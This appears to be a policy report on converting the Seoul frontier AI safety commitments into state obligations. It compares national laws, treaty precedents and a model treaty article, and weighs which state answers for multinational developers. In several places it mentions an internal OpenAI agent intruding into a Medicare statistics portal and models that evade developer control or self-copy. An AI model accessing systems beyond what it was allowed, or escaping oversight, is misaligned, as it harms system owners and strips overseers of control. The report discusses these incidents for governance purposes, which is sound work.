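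Most of the large American developers signed the code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Act still binds Meta, but Meta has to prove compliance in another way, which is probably harder. No company can escape a Seoul-style obligation by refusing to sign the code. The main weakness of a voluntary UN register was that companies could escape such obligations by staying out of it.

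The EU's potential fines are also much larger. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, a 3% fine is $600 million, while a violation in California costs at most $1 million. But the Commission could not fine the developers of these models until 2 August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how strictly it will judge them. The EU's approach depends heavily on that judgment, so a government without a technically competent supervisor could copy California's law more easily.

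### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of systems above a compute threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents. They must also report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative to deal with the ministry.

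The Act puts several Seoul promises into law but enforces them weakly. If a developer neglects its duties, the ministry can order it to comply, and only a company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won. The government also announced that it would not impose fines for at least the first year. The Act doesn't require developers to publish anything about severe risks, so Samsung, which had published no full framework by the end of 2025, would not necessarily have to publish one now.

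China addresses catastrophic risk from AI largely in documents other than its binding rules. Seven government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* in 2023. A provider whose service could influence public opinion has to carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities, who can order it to suspend the service if it seriously breaks the rules. Under a national standard for testing, the provider keeps a bank of at least 2,000 questions, runs at least 1,000 of them, and needs acceptable answers to 90% or more. Most of the risks the standard lists concern content, such as political subversion, discrimination and false information. The measures do not apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China, so they would not cover an internal agent like the one in the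 Medicare case.

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025, covers loss of human control and help with weapons of mass destruction. Its recommendations to developers, providers and users are voluntary. China could truthfully report to the UN that it has strict AI rules, even though those rules do not require a developer to say at what point a model becomes too dangerous. However, China already has the supervisor, the filing system and the power to suspend services that it would need to enforce such a requirement.

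### Which rules got through

CSIS compared nine texts up to June 2026: six bills and laws from American states, the safety chapter of the EU code, the Seoul commitments, and a proposal by Anthropic for transparency rules. Four measures recur in all of them:

- a safety framework or similar protocol
- publication of the framework, often with parts removed
- an assessment of the model's dangerous capabilities
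- measures to reduce the risks

Nearly all the texts also require developers to secure their models, and most protect whistleblowers. They differ much more in which harms they cover. The American bills generally define a catastrophe as more than 50 or 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage. The EU includes violations of fundamental rights and harm to the environment.

The comparison also showed that modest rules close to existing industry practice became law, while the heaviest ones failed. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have imposed duties on owners of computing clusters and required developers to be able to shut down a model completely. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan contains the shutdown requirement. Legislators removed mandatory outside evaluation from drafts of both SB 53 and the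 RAISE Act.

The sample is small, and the bills are not independent. The same companies, experts and campaign groups worked on many of them, and once SB 53 passed, legislators elsewhere had an obvious model. The result shows only what was politically possible in a few places between 2024 and mid-2026. CSIS itself argues that the modest measures probably aren't enough.

It may also be getting easier to pass stricter laws. Illinois approved a bill, SB 315, that does require outside evaluation. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Newsom signed two laws that month setting up state systems to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors. These laws do not require developers to hire an auditor, but they remove a standard objection to such a requirement, that nobody knows who is qualified.

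### The gap in US federal law

The American government tests frontier models only with the developers' agreement. By May 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, and had renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

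President Trump added a second scheme on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Federal agencies set a classified benchmark for how well a model can hack. If a model exceeds it, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get access. The order rules out mandatory licensing or approval and gives the government no power to delay or block a release (CADE's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models*).

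The White House decided not to publish the details of its AI model evaluation framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, as Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Keeping a hacking benchmark secret is defensible, since a published test could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass it. It is harder to see why the reporting procedures must be secret. Other countries cannot rely on a scheme if they don't know what it covers.

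The federal government can still restrict models through export controls. On 12 June, ten days after the order, it issued a directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Forlini writes that this effectively took the models off the market until the company had strengthened their security. The directive was more drastic than anything California or New York law allows. It relied on a law written for other purposes, and the government had published no standard that the company could have met in advance.

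The FRONTIER Act would supply such standards. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July with four co-sponsors. They drew it from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, each with the duties of the tiers below it:

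| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over three years, has revenue above $50 million and spends at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the government |
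| Very large | Over three years, has revenue above $5 billion and spends at least $10 billion | Have a licensed verifier judge, at least every six months, whether its risk management is adequate |

The bill combines the Californian and European techniques. A company writes its own framework and must follow it, but an under secretary in the Commerce Department sets minimum requirements for its contents. The auditor checks compliance, and the verifier checks whether the company's approach is good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. People in other countries might share the risk but few of the benefits, which makes the test strange from their point of view.

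Fines can reach $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a company that ignored the law for a year could owe $365 million. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with possible renewal. Anyone who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years. The executive branch could restrict a model for imminent catastrophic risk only through these orders, which would make improvised measures like the June directive harder to justify.

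The Medicare intrusion would have a better chance of counting as an incident under this bill than under California's law, because a "loss of control" does not have to injure anyone. The bill leaves the phrase undefined, so OpenAI could dispute it. If the intrusion counted, and if OpenAI first understood what happened on 12 August, its report would have been due on 15 August. But the report would have gone to the Commerce Department, and the bill does not require anyone to warn a foreign government. A UN text would have to add that requirement even if Congress passed the bill unchanged.

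The FRONTIER Act does not look close to passing. LegiScan's record of the bill, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows no action after the House referred it to two committees on 23 July. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Lau and colleagues write that Senate Republicans blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

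### Why state laws do not settle what the United States could promise

California's SB 53 already covers much of the American AI industry, so an American diplomat could reasonably mention it in a national report to the UN. It would be harder to promise that the law will stay in force. Under the US Constitution, only the federal government can make treaties, but California's legislature could repeal SB 53 without federal approval.

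The federal government might also get rid of the law itself. In December 2025, according to CSIS, Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from requiring developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents. The earlier draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, but the FRONTIER Act sets no end date. If Congress passed it, a federal duty would replace the state ones, and the United States would have a firmer commitment to offer other countries. The risk for those countries is that Congress overrides state laws and puts little in their place.

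Under international law, a country is responsible for the conduct of its states and provinces, and cannot use its own constitution to excuse breaking a treaty. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review the cases of 51 Mexicans because the authorities had not properly told them of their right to consular help. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that neither the ruling nor a memorandum from President George W. Bush could compel Texan courts to comply unless Congress passed a law. Texas executed one of the men, José Medellín, that August, putting the United States in breach of its international obligations.

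A U.S. promise on safety frameworks that relied on California and New York law would carry the same risk. If either state weakened its law, the federal government would be responsible for a gap that only Congress could reliably close. Any firm U.S. promise therefore needs a federal statute, either before ratification or soon after.

### Which Seoul promises have become law

Companies have acted on their promise to hold back dangerous models more often than legislators have written it into law. Anthropic limited Mythos to selected organisations in April 2026. Lau and colleagues report that in September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Both companies acted voluntarily, and another developer could have decided differently.

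Voluntary restraint also carries a legal risk that a statute could reduce. After Anthropic and OpenAI said they would slow down, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action accusing both companies, along with Google and SpaceXAI, of breaking antitrust law by coordinating. Whatever the merits of that case, a company is in a much safer legal position if it stops because the law requires it than if it stops after a competitor has agreed to do the same. Florida is asking a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If it succeeds, OpenAI will face roughly the kind of requirement that no American legislature has been willing to impose across the industry.

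The table below compares the laws with the eight Seoul commitments. It splits commitment IV in two because legislators have treated its halves very differently.

| Seoul commitment | European Union | California and New York | South Korea | China | How widely enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mainly content risks | Widely |
| II. Set thresholds | In the code | Yes, the company's own | No explicit duty | Voluntary guidance only | In part |
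| III. Apply measures to reduce risks | Yes | Yes, as the company's framework describes | Yes | Mainly for content and data | Widely |
| IV(a). Set a procedure for models that reach a threshold | In the code | Must explain how it decides on release | No explicit duty | No | In part |
| IV(b). Do not develop or deploy if risks stay too high | In the code; the Commission can also have a model withdrawn | No | No | No such duty, though regulators can suspend services | Almost nowhere |
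| V. Keep investing, and follow emerging standards | Must keep methods up to date | Yearly review; no duty to invest | No explicit duty | Standards for content | Rarely |
| VI. Keep to the commitments and assign staff | Staff and resources, in the code | Must comply with its own framework | Must have a risk-management system | In part | In part |
| VII. Be open to the public | Summaries, where necessary | Framework and model reports | Reports to the ministry only | Filings with the regulator | Mainly in the American states |
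| VIII. Explain how outsiders take part | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Must disclose any use of them | No | No | In part |

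## What would an international duty to require safety frameworks say?

An international duty could require each state to make its frontier developers publish a safety framework, follow it and name someone responsible for it. This part would be easy to draft because the European Union and California have already put versions of it into law. Deciding where to set a threshold and when a developer must stop would be much harder, because no treaty or statute specifies either. Earlier agreements about private companies suggest that a short article can work, provided states also agree on some minimum content and give a national authority the power to enforce it.

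### The eight commitments as duties of a state

Converting the company pledges into state obligations mostly requires changing their grammar. For example, "We will publish a safety framework" becomes "Each state shall require frontier developers under its jurisdiction to publish a safety framework". The table rewords the rest of the Seoul text in the same way. Which state has jurisdiction over a company that works in several countries is a separate question.

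| Seoul promise | Each state shall require frontier developers under its jurisdiction to… | What the state needs |
|---|---|---|
| Opening promise | publish a safety framework, and every revision with reasons | A law |
| I. Assess risks | assess each frontier model before and during training, and before release | A supervisor that can judge the assessments |
| II. Set thresholds | set thresholds at which severe risks are intolerable, with examples | Agreement on where thresholds lie |
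| III. Reduce risks | apply measures that keep risks below the thresholds | A supervisor that can test the measures |
| IV(a). Follow a procedure at the threshold | continue with a model only if the remaining risk is below the threshold | Agreement on how to measure the remaining risk |
| IV(b). Hold back a model | stop developing and deploying a model if nothing brings the risk down far enough | Someone with the authority to decide that this point has come |
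| V. Keep investing | keep their methods in line with international standards | Standards worth following |
| VI. Keep to the commitments | follow the framework, and assign people and money to it | A law to make them name someone, a supervisor for the rest |
| VII. Be open | publish how they do all this, and give the supervisor what they withhold | A law, and a secure way to receive secrets |
| VIII. Explain the role of outsiders | disclose whether and how outsiders check their work | A law |

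The commitments to publish a framework, name a responsible officer and disclose information can become legal requirements almost unchanged, because anyone can check whether a framework is online and whether it names an officer. Commitment VII could even become firmer. The Seoul commitments let each company decide what is too sensitive to publish, but a state could demand the full text and have its own officials decide what to redact.

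Commitments I and III and most of VI need a supervisor. A company can write that it has assessed a model for biological risks, but only someone with access to the results can tell whether the tests were any good. The Seoul text already relies on such a supervisor where it provides for home governments to evaluate models or receive confidential details. In a text for states, those roles become duties of the government, which has to keep an office that can do the work. Commitment V also becomes a duty of governments, because no official can say whether a company invests enough in the science of risk assessment. It makes more sense for states to promise to fund that science and help write the standards.

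Nobody yet knows how to translate commitments II and IV properly into obligations of states. In AGORA's copy of the Seoul text, companies may define thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting where people use the model or other factors. Two companies can therefore set thresholds that no one can compare. A state that only has to make companies set thresholds would also comply if those thresholds were absurd. For example, a developer that promised to stop once its model had an even chance of killing a million people would have set a threshold, explained it and given an example.

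### Breaking the circle

Under commitment II, a company's thresholds should align with international agreements that its home government has joined. If such an agreement only required states to make developers keep to their own thresholds, each document would refer to the other and neither would contain a limit.

Governments did intend to develop shared risk thresholds. The day after the companies made their pledge, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU adopted the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The United Arab Emirates joined this statement, but China did not. The ministers recognised that governments have a role in identifying thresholds, and planned to develop proposals with companies and researchers before the French summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI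 risks* presented this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. The French summit took place in February 2025 without any shared thresholds in place.

One solution is to start from what states have already banned. All six home states belong to the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, and each has to stop people on its territory from making such weapons. The ministers' wording fits these duties. They said a risk could be severe if a model could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using these weapons. "Meaningfully" still needs a test, because textbooks can also give some help. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a proposal by the researcher Luca Righetti to run a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon. A treaty could limit how much more often people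 succeed with the model than without it. If 5% of unaided volunteers and 30% of those using the model completed a harmless stand-in for the task, the model would have raised the success rate sixfold, and states could debate whether that increase is too large.

The ministers also named models that can evade human oversight, for instance by copying themselves without permission. No existing treaty deals with that, so drafters would probably have to borrow from the companies' frameworks. This would do little harm if they borrowed only once and put what they took in a dated list that does not change when a company rewrites its framework.

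### Space, baby formula and human rights

Drafters have three useful precedents for governing companies through states, and they differ a lot in how much they ask.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has the shortest wording. Article VI was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted only governments in space, and the United States, which wanted to allow companies. It lets companies take part but requires "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state. It also makes states internationally responsible for national activities in space, whoever carries them out. Most lawyers read this as stricter than due diligence, since a state answers for its companies' breaches of the treaty as if they were its own, however carefully it supervised the companies. Under a similar rule for AI, Australia would not have had to prove that the United States neglected anything before the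 Medicare intrusion, but it would still have had to show that the intrusion broke an international rule.

Article VI has no deadline for passing laws and no definition of supervision. Norway passed a brief law on launches in 1969, but the United States did not pass its main law on commercial launches until 1984. Where a licensing system exists, regulators can punish violations. In January 2018 an American start-up called Swarm launched four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket, although the US communications regulator had refused permission because they might be too small to track. The regulator fined Swarm $900,000, but by then the satellites had been in orbit for most of a year. A rocket launch is much harder to hide than an AI agent running inside a company.

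The World Health Organization (WHO) took almost the opposite approach to baby formula. In the 1970s campaigners accused Nestlé and other companies of persuading mothers in poor countries to give up breastfeeding for formula, which they often had to mix with unsafe water. In 1981 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted the International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes as a recommendation, by 118 votes to 1, with the United States against. Much of the code is detailed rules for companies, such as not advertising formula to the public and not giving mothers free samples. Governments "should" put these rules into effect in whatever way suits their legal systems, and manufacturers should follow them whether or not a government has acted.

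Countries were slow to write the code into law. UNICEF's *Marketing of breast-milk substitutes* (2020) counted 136 of 194 countries with some legal measure. By March 2024, 43 years after the code was adopted, there were 146, according to Dairy Business MEA's *WHO report highlights gaps in implementation of Breast-Milk Substitute marketing regulations* (2024). Only 33 of these, or 17% of all countries, had laws substantially in line with the code. Another 40 had laws that were moderately aligned, 73 had enacted only some provisions, and the remaining 48 countries had no legal measures. PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, reported in 2026 that only 45% of Latin American and Caribbean countries had adopted measures.

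According to WHO's *Marketing of breast-milk substitutes* (2026), countries whose laws follow the code more closely tend to have higher rates of exclusive and continued breastfeeding, though this may be because governments that care about breastfeeding are more likely to pass such laws. Frontier AI would need far fewer laws than formula does. Formula is sold everywhere, so the code needs a law in nearly every country, whereas laws in the United States and China could cover most frontier developers.

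The third precedent is a binding treaty on AI itself. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024. Its duties look quite close to the Seoul ones. Under Article 16, states must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including testing before first use where appropriate (Council of Europe, 2024). States must also set up independent oversight, report on their progress within two years of joining, and consider whether certain uses call for a ban or moratorium.

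Article 3 then makes the most important part, applying the treaty's duties to private companies, optional. A state must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, it must "address risks and impacts", but it may do so by applying the treaty's duties or by taking "other appropriate measures". Stoyanova argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the setting of the negotiations affected how the treaty covers public authorities and private actors. The treaty also excludes national defence, and states need not apply it to national security. Research on systems not yet available is exempt too, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer's internal agents might well fall under that exemption.

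States declare their choice when they sign or ratify. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists three declarations. Norway will apply the treaty's duties to private companies, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without naming any. In late October 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories, including the United States and Canada, but only the EU had ratified it. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, so it is not yet in force. The loose wording may have helped win American support, but a frontier AI agreement that let states choose how far to bind companies would leave out nearly all frontier AI developers.

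### What stronger treaties would have governments require

Researchers and campaigners have proposed much heavier duties. After reviewing earlier proposals, Scholefield and colleagues recommend a "conditional AI safety treaty", which would work roughly like this:

1. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, agree on a compute threshold and revise it as methods improve.
2. States require audits of every model above the threshold. Public evaluators examine the model's inner workings at set intervals during development, as well as its answers.
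3. States also require audits of each developer's security, risk management and safety culture. Accredited private firms could do this work.
4. Cloud companies have to identify their customers and report how much computing they use.
5. If the institutes judge that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the state makes sure that its development pauses.

The treaty would ideally cover government and military models as well as commercial ones. The researchers think it could work only if both the United States and China took part.

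The big change from Seoul is that a public institute, rather than the company, judges whether the company has reached its own limit. This settles who applies commitment IV, but the institute still needs grounds for its decision. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's institute as acknowledging that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. They also report Righetti's point that a model that fails a test of biology knowledge probably can't help much with a weapon, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions is easier than working in a laboratory. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, whose proposals appear in the review, would instead make developers produce "affirmative evidence of safety", but they accept that developers cannot yet fully do so.

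The proposals also disagree widely about which models to cover. Miotti and Wasil suggest a threshold of 10²¹ operations, Tolga Bilge 10²³, Robert Trager and colleagues 10²⁴ and the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely stay coherent for a few paragraphs, at about 2 × 10²¹, so the lowest threshold would cover many harmless models. Bilge would also ban models above 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. This is only slightly more than Belfield's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, so the ban would outlaw the largest models already in use.

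Belfield's own plan is more gradual. Companies would first tell the government about large training runs, later submit a risk assessment before each run, and eventually need approval. Security rules would tighten similarly, data centres would report how customers use their chips, and independent testers would examine models before release. An international agency would align the national rules, and access to advanced chips would be the incentive to take part. Each step extends something a government was already doing or planning in 2024, which makes the plan easier to start but also easier to undo. In January 2025, for example, President Trump revoked the American order on reporting large training runs.

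### Four choices before drafting

The first choice is whether states promise a result or an effort. A government controls whether it proposes a law and when the law starts, so it can reasonably promise to have one by a certain date. It can't guarantee that no developer will ever break that law. In its 2011 opinion on seabed mining, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea read a state's "responsibility to ensure" as an obligation of conduct, meaning effort, even though "ensure", a word drafters often use, sounds like a promise of results. For AI, the sensible combination is an obligation of result for legislation and an obligation of conduct for enforcement.

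The text can also be either a treaty or a recommendation. A treaty is binding, but that does not make states act quickly. The United States took seventeen years to pass its launch law under a treaty that set no deadline. The General Assembly could adopt the article as a recommendation, using "should", and states that were ready could later sign the same article as a treaty, using "shall".

Drafters must also decide how much detail to put in the article. If it contains every detail, it will soon be wrong, but if it refers only to "best practice", a state can pick whichever practice it likes. Scholefield and colleagues discuss framework conventions, in which states first agree on general duties and add the details later through protocols. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, who favour this approach for AI, advise listing the protocols at the start, with dates for negotiating them. For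 a single duty, it is simpler to put the lasting obligations in the article and the thresholds in an annex.

Finally, the text has to define who is covered. A compute threshold alone would miss small, dangerous models, so the supervisor also needs the power to designate models, as the European Commission can. The duty should apply to public bodies as well as companies, or the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi could escape it. States would probably insist on exempting models that only their armed forces use, but a company that also sells the model to civilians should remain covered.

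### A model article

> **Safety frameworks for frontier AI**
>
> 1. Within 18 months of joining, each Party shall require by law that every frontier developer under its jurisdiction, public or private:
>    - (a) publish a safety framework, every earlier version and the reasons for each change;
>    - (b) set thresholds at least as strict as those in the Annex, and explain how an outsider could tell that a model had reached one;
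>    - (c) assess each frontier model against these thresholds during training, before release and before general use by its own staff;
>    - (d) stop developing, using and releasing a model if it cannot keep the risks below a threshold;
>    - (e) follow its framework, and name a senior officer responsible for compliance.
> 2. The law shall forbid a developer to loosen a threshold for a model that has already reached it.
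> 3. Each Party shall give a public authority the staff, access and powers it needs to check compliance, punish breaches and suspend work on a model.
> 4. Each Party shall report every year on what its authority has examined, found and ordered.
> 5. The Parties shall review the Annex every year. A change takes effect for all Parties six months after its adoption, unless a third of them object.
>
> **Annex, first version.** A frontier model is one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or that a Party's authority designates as similarly capable. This excludes models that only armed forces use. The thresholds must at least cover any model that could:
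>    - (i) meaningfully help a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon;
>    - (ii) carry out a damaging attack on essential services largely by itself;
>    - (iii) evade its developer's control.

Such a law would prohibit several things that companies have done since Seoul. Cohere would have to set capability thresholds. Google DeepMind could not justify releasing a model above a threshold by arguing that a rival's model was just as dangerous. Anthropic could drop its promise to pause unilaterally, but the duty to stop in paragraph 1(d) would still apply to it and its competitors.

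The article might not have prevented the Medicare intrusion. OpenAI would have had to assess the agent before its staff used it generally. But safety frameworks mainly address catastrophic risks, so a model that can get into a poorly protected statistics portal may fall far below any threshold in the Annex.

### Would it fix weak practice in law?

At first it probably would. The words "meaningfully" and "damaging" in the Annex are no more exact than those in company frameworks. The states that host developers would have the most influence over the first version and are unlikely to accept anything their companies strongly oppose. Some companies might then weaken their frameworks to the required minimum.

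Some companies have been loosening their frameworks, however, and even a weak minimum would stop them from going below it. The World Health Assembly called its 1981 code a minimum requirement, and most countries still fall short of it, so that minimum has worked more as a distant target than as a ceiling. The Annex could also start with the only threshold that has firm roots in existing treaties, the one on biological and chemical weapons, and measure it by trials with volunteers, because one measurable limit would be more useful than three vague ones.

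### Would it go out of date?

Suppose that better methods cut the computing needed for a given model to a third each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations when the Parties finish one review would take about 2 × 10²⁵ eighteen months later, when changes from the next review took effect. By then a developer could build an equally dangerous model well below the threshold. The authority could still use its power to designate that model, but only if it knew what the developer was building. Scholefield and colleagues cite other researchers who want to revise compute thresholds every couple of months, which diplomats could not do. The Parties might let the safety institutes set the threshold and keep control of the list of dangers themselves.

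The rule on objections comes from shipping. Under the 1960 version of the main treaty on safety at sea, an amendment needed acceptance from two thirds of the members, and none of the amendments that governments agreed between 1966 and 1973 got enough acceptances. Under the 1974 version, a technical amendment takes effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the members or from members with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Host states would probably want an equivalent of the tonnage rule, such as a veto for states with half of the world's AI chips, which would in practice let the United States block an amendment alone.

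Updating the international text doesn't update national law, though. The breast-milk code predates the web, and in a 2025 WHO resolution member states acknowledged that applying it online requires new national rules and specific legal duties, including for influencer marketing. Fewer than 20% of countries explicitly ban online promotion, according to the Global Breastfeeding Collective's *Regulating Digital Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes*. Countries that joined the AI treaty could keep their laws current by having them refer to "the Annex as amended". But some parliaments would object to letting an international meeting change their law, and some constitutions would not allow it.

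### Could a state comply on paper?

Halvia, the invented state, would breach paragraph 3 as soon as it joined, because its AI office can fine developers but not stop a release. It could fix that with a one-line amendment to its AI Safety Act. It would be harder to settle whether the office's 40 staff are enough, because the duty to provide "the staff it needs" is an obligation of conduct, and Halvia could argue for years that it had complied. South Korea would have a similar argument about whether a maximum fine of about $20,000 gives its ministry the power to "punish breaches" by some of the world's richest companies.

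The yearly report in paragraph 4 would reveal some of this. Other Parties could ask how many assessments the authority had read, how many tests it had repeated, and whether it had ever told a developer to wait. They would learn less from a year without any orders to wait, because the developers might all have stayed below their thresholds or the authority might not have looked closely. A government that did not want to delay its most valuable company could accurately report that its officials had examined every assessment and issued no such orders.

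## Which state would answer for a developer that works in several countries?

The state where a developer has its headquarters should normally answer for it first, because that government can question the people who decide what to build. But the company may train its models in a second country and sell them in a third, where the headquarters state has little power. A workable rule would give different duties to the states that host the company's managers, computers and customers. A developer could still try to choose its supervisor by moving, as shipowners do, though the largest developers would find this much harder than shipowners do.

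### Four ways to pick the state

The Seoul text's headquarters test is simple, but it can make one state answer for work done in another. Google DeepMind has its head office in London, but it belongs to Google, which signed at Seoul and has its headquarters in California. Only the American government answers for the London laboratory under this test. The text also leaves open what counts as a headquarters when a company registers in one country and keeps its managers in another.

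Consider Lantern Labs, the invented developer from Halvia. Suppose it trains its models in rented data centres in Brenna, sells mostly to customers in Corland and belongs to an investment group in Dovia. Each test picks a different state:

| Test | Who answers | What that government can find out | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Halvia | Plans, test results and incidents, from managers and staff | Any project, through an order to the managers |
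| Place of training | Brenna | Who rents the chips, how many and for how long | A training run, through an order to the data centre |
| Place of sale | Corland | How the released model behaves, and whatever Corland demands as a condition of sale | Sales in Corland |
| Control | Dovia | Budgets and board papers | Projects that the owner can veto |

Halvia has the best information, but Brenna can act faster. If Lantern's managers ignored an order to stop, a data-centre operator in Brenna could cut off their chips within minutes. However, Brenna's officials would see only a large computing job and would not know what the model could do unless Halvia or Lantern told them. Lantern could also copy the finished weights to another country the same day.

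The European Union relies on the place of sale. The AI Act also covers foreign providers that don't sell their systems in the EU but intend the output to be used there. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) quotes the Act's reason for this, which is to "prevent the circumvention of this Regulation". A state with a large market has leverage over a company that wants to sell there, but not over a model that the company keeps for itself. The OpenAI agent that got into the Medicare portal was internal, so under this test no state would have answered for it.

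The control test is most useful for preventing evasion. If Lantern moved its head office to a country with no AI law, Dovia would still be answerable. But many developers have investors in several countries and no majority owner. Another weakness is that Dovia's officials might learn about a dangerous project only when it appeared in a budget.

For models with downloadable weights, the headquarters state's duty has to apply before release. Once Lantern publishes a model's weights, a user in a fifth country can copy them, strip out the safeguards and run the model on private machines, and none of the four governments can recall that copy. Corland could ban the download, but its residents could get the file elsewhere. Only Halvia, the headquarters state, would have both seen the test results and had the power to forbid publication.

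### Would developers move to lenient states?

Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of United Nations University, warns in the university's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026) that developers may respond to burdensome safety audits by moving to countries with fewer rules, but he gives no example of one that has. OpenAI has issued a similar warning, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which disputes the argument. A company has an interest in giving legislators this warning whether or not it would leave.

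The AI agent company Manus did move, though apparently to get closer to American money and technology rather than to escape safety rules. The start-up behind it had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In 2025 it turned Manus into a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, and that December Meta bought it (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026)). Although Manus was by then a Singapore company, China blocked the sale on national security grounds. By June, Meta had shut Manus's staff out of its internal data systems (The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026)), and Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China (The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026)). In August it announced that it would operate independently again (CNA's *AI firm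 Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026)).

Manus was also unusually easy to move, because it had built its agent on other companies' models. A frontier developer would be harder to move, because it needs enormous numbers of chips and the electricity to run them. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked, and China about 15%. American companies design most of the best chips, and American export rules affect which countries can buy them. Leading researchers cluster in a few cities and may not want to leave. A developer that moved would still have to follow European law to sell in Europe.

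A developer can move its training to another country more easily than its head office. In May 2025, OpenAI and G42 announced plans for a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, which OpenAI could use while keeping its head office in San Francisco. This is a good reason to place separate duties on the state where training takes place, although the United States also has some control over the campus because its chips need American permission.

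Countries with small AI industries do not necessarily have lenient rules, either. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile had drafted comprehensive bills with mandatory duties, while Japan and Singapore relied on voluntary tools. Legislators may still weaken or drop these bills, and the study leaves open whether small AI industries and strict rules generally go together.

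On this evidence, a duty to publish a safety framework would probably not drive a leading developer abroad, since writing a framework costs far less than moving. An order to stop developing a model worth billions of dollars might lead it to move, though even then moving one training run would be easier than moving the company.

### What happened with ships

Shipowners can change which state is responsible for a ship with little more than paperwork. Every ship needs a nationality, and the state whose flag it flies must supervise it. An owner who uses a "flag of convenience" registers the ship in a country with low fees, low taxes or light rules. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's shipping capacity, although most of the owners are based elsewhere. Companies in Virginia run the Liberian and Marshallese registries.

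The law of the sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but in 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) held that other states cannot challenge a ship's registration on the grounds that this link is weak. An AI treaty that made the headquarters state answerable for a developer without defining a headquarters could similarly leave other states unable to challenge a developer's weak link to that state.

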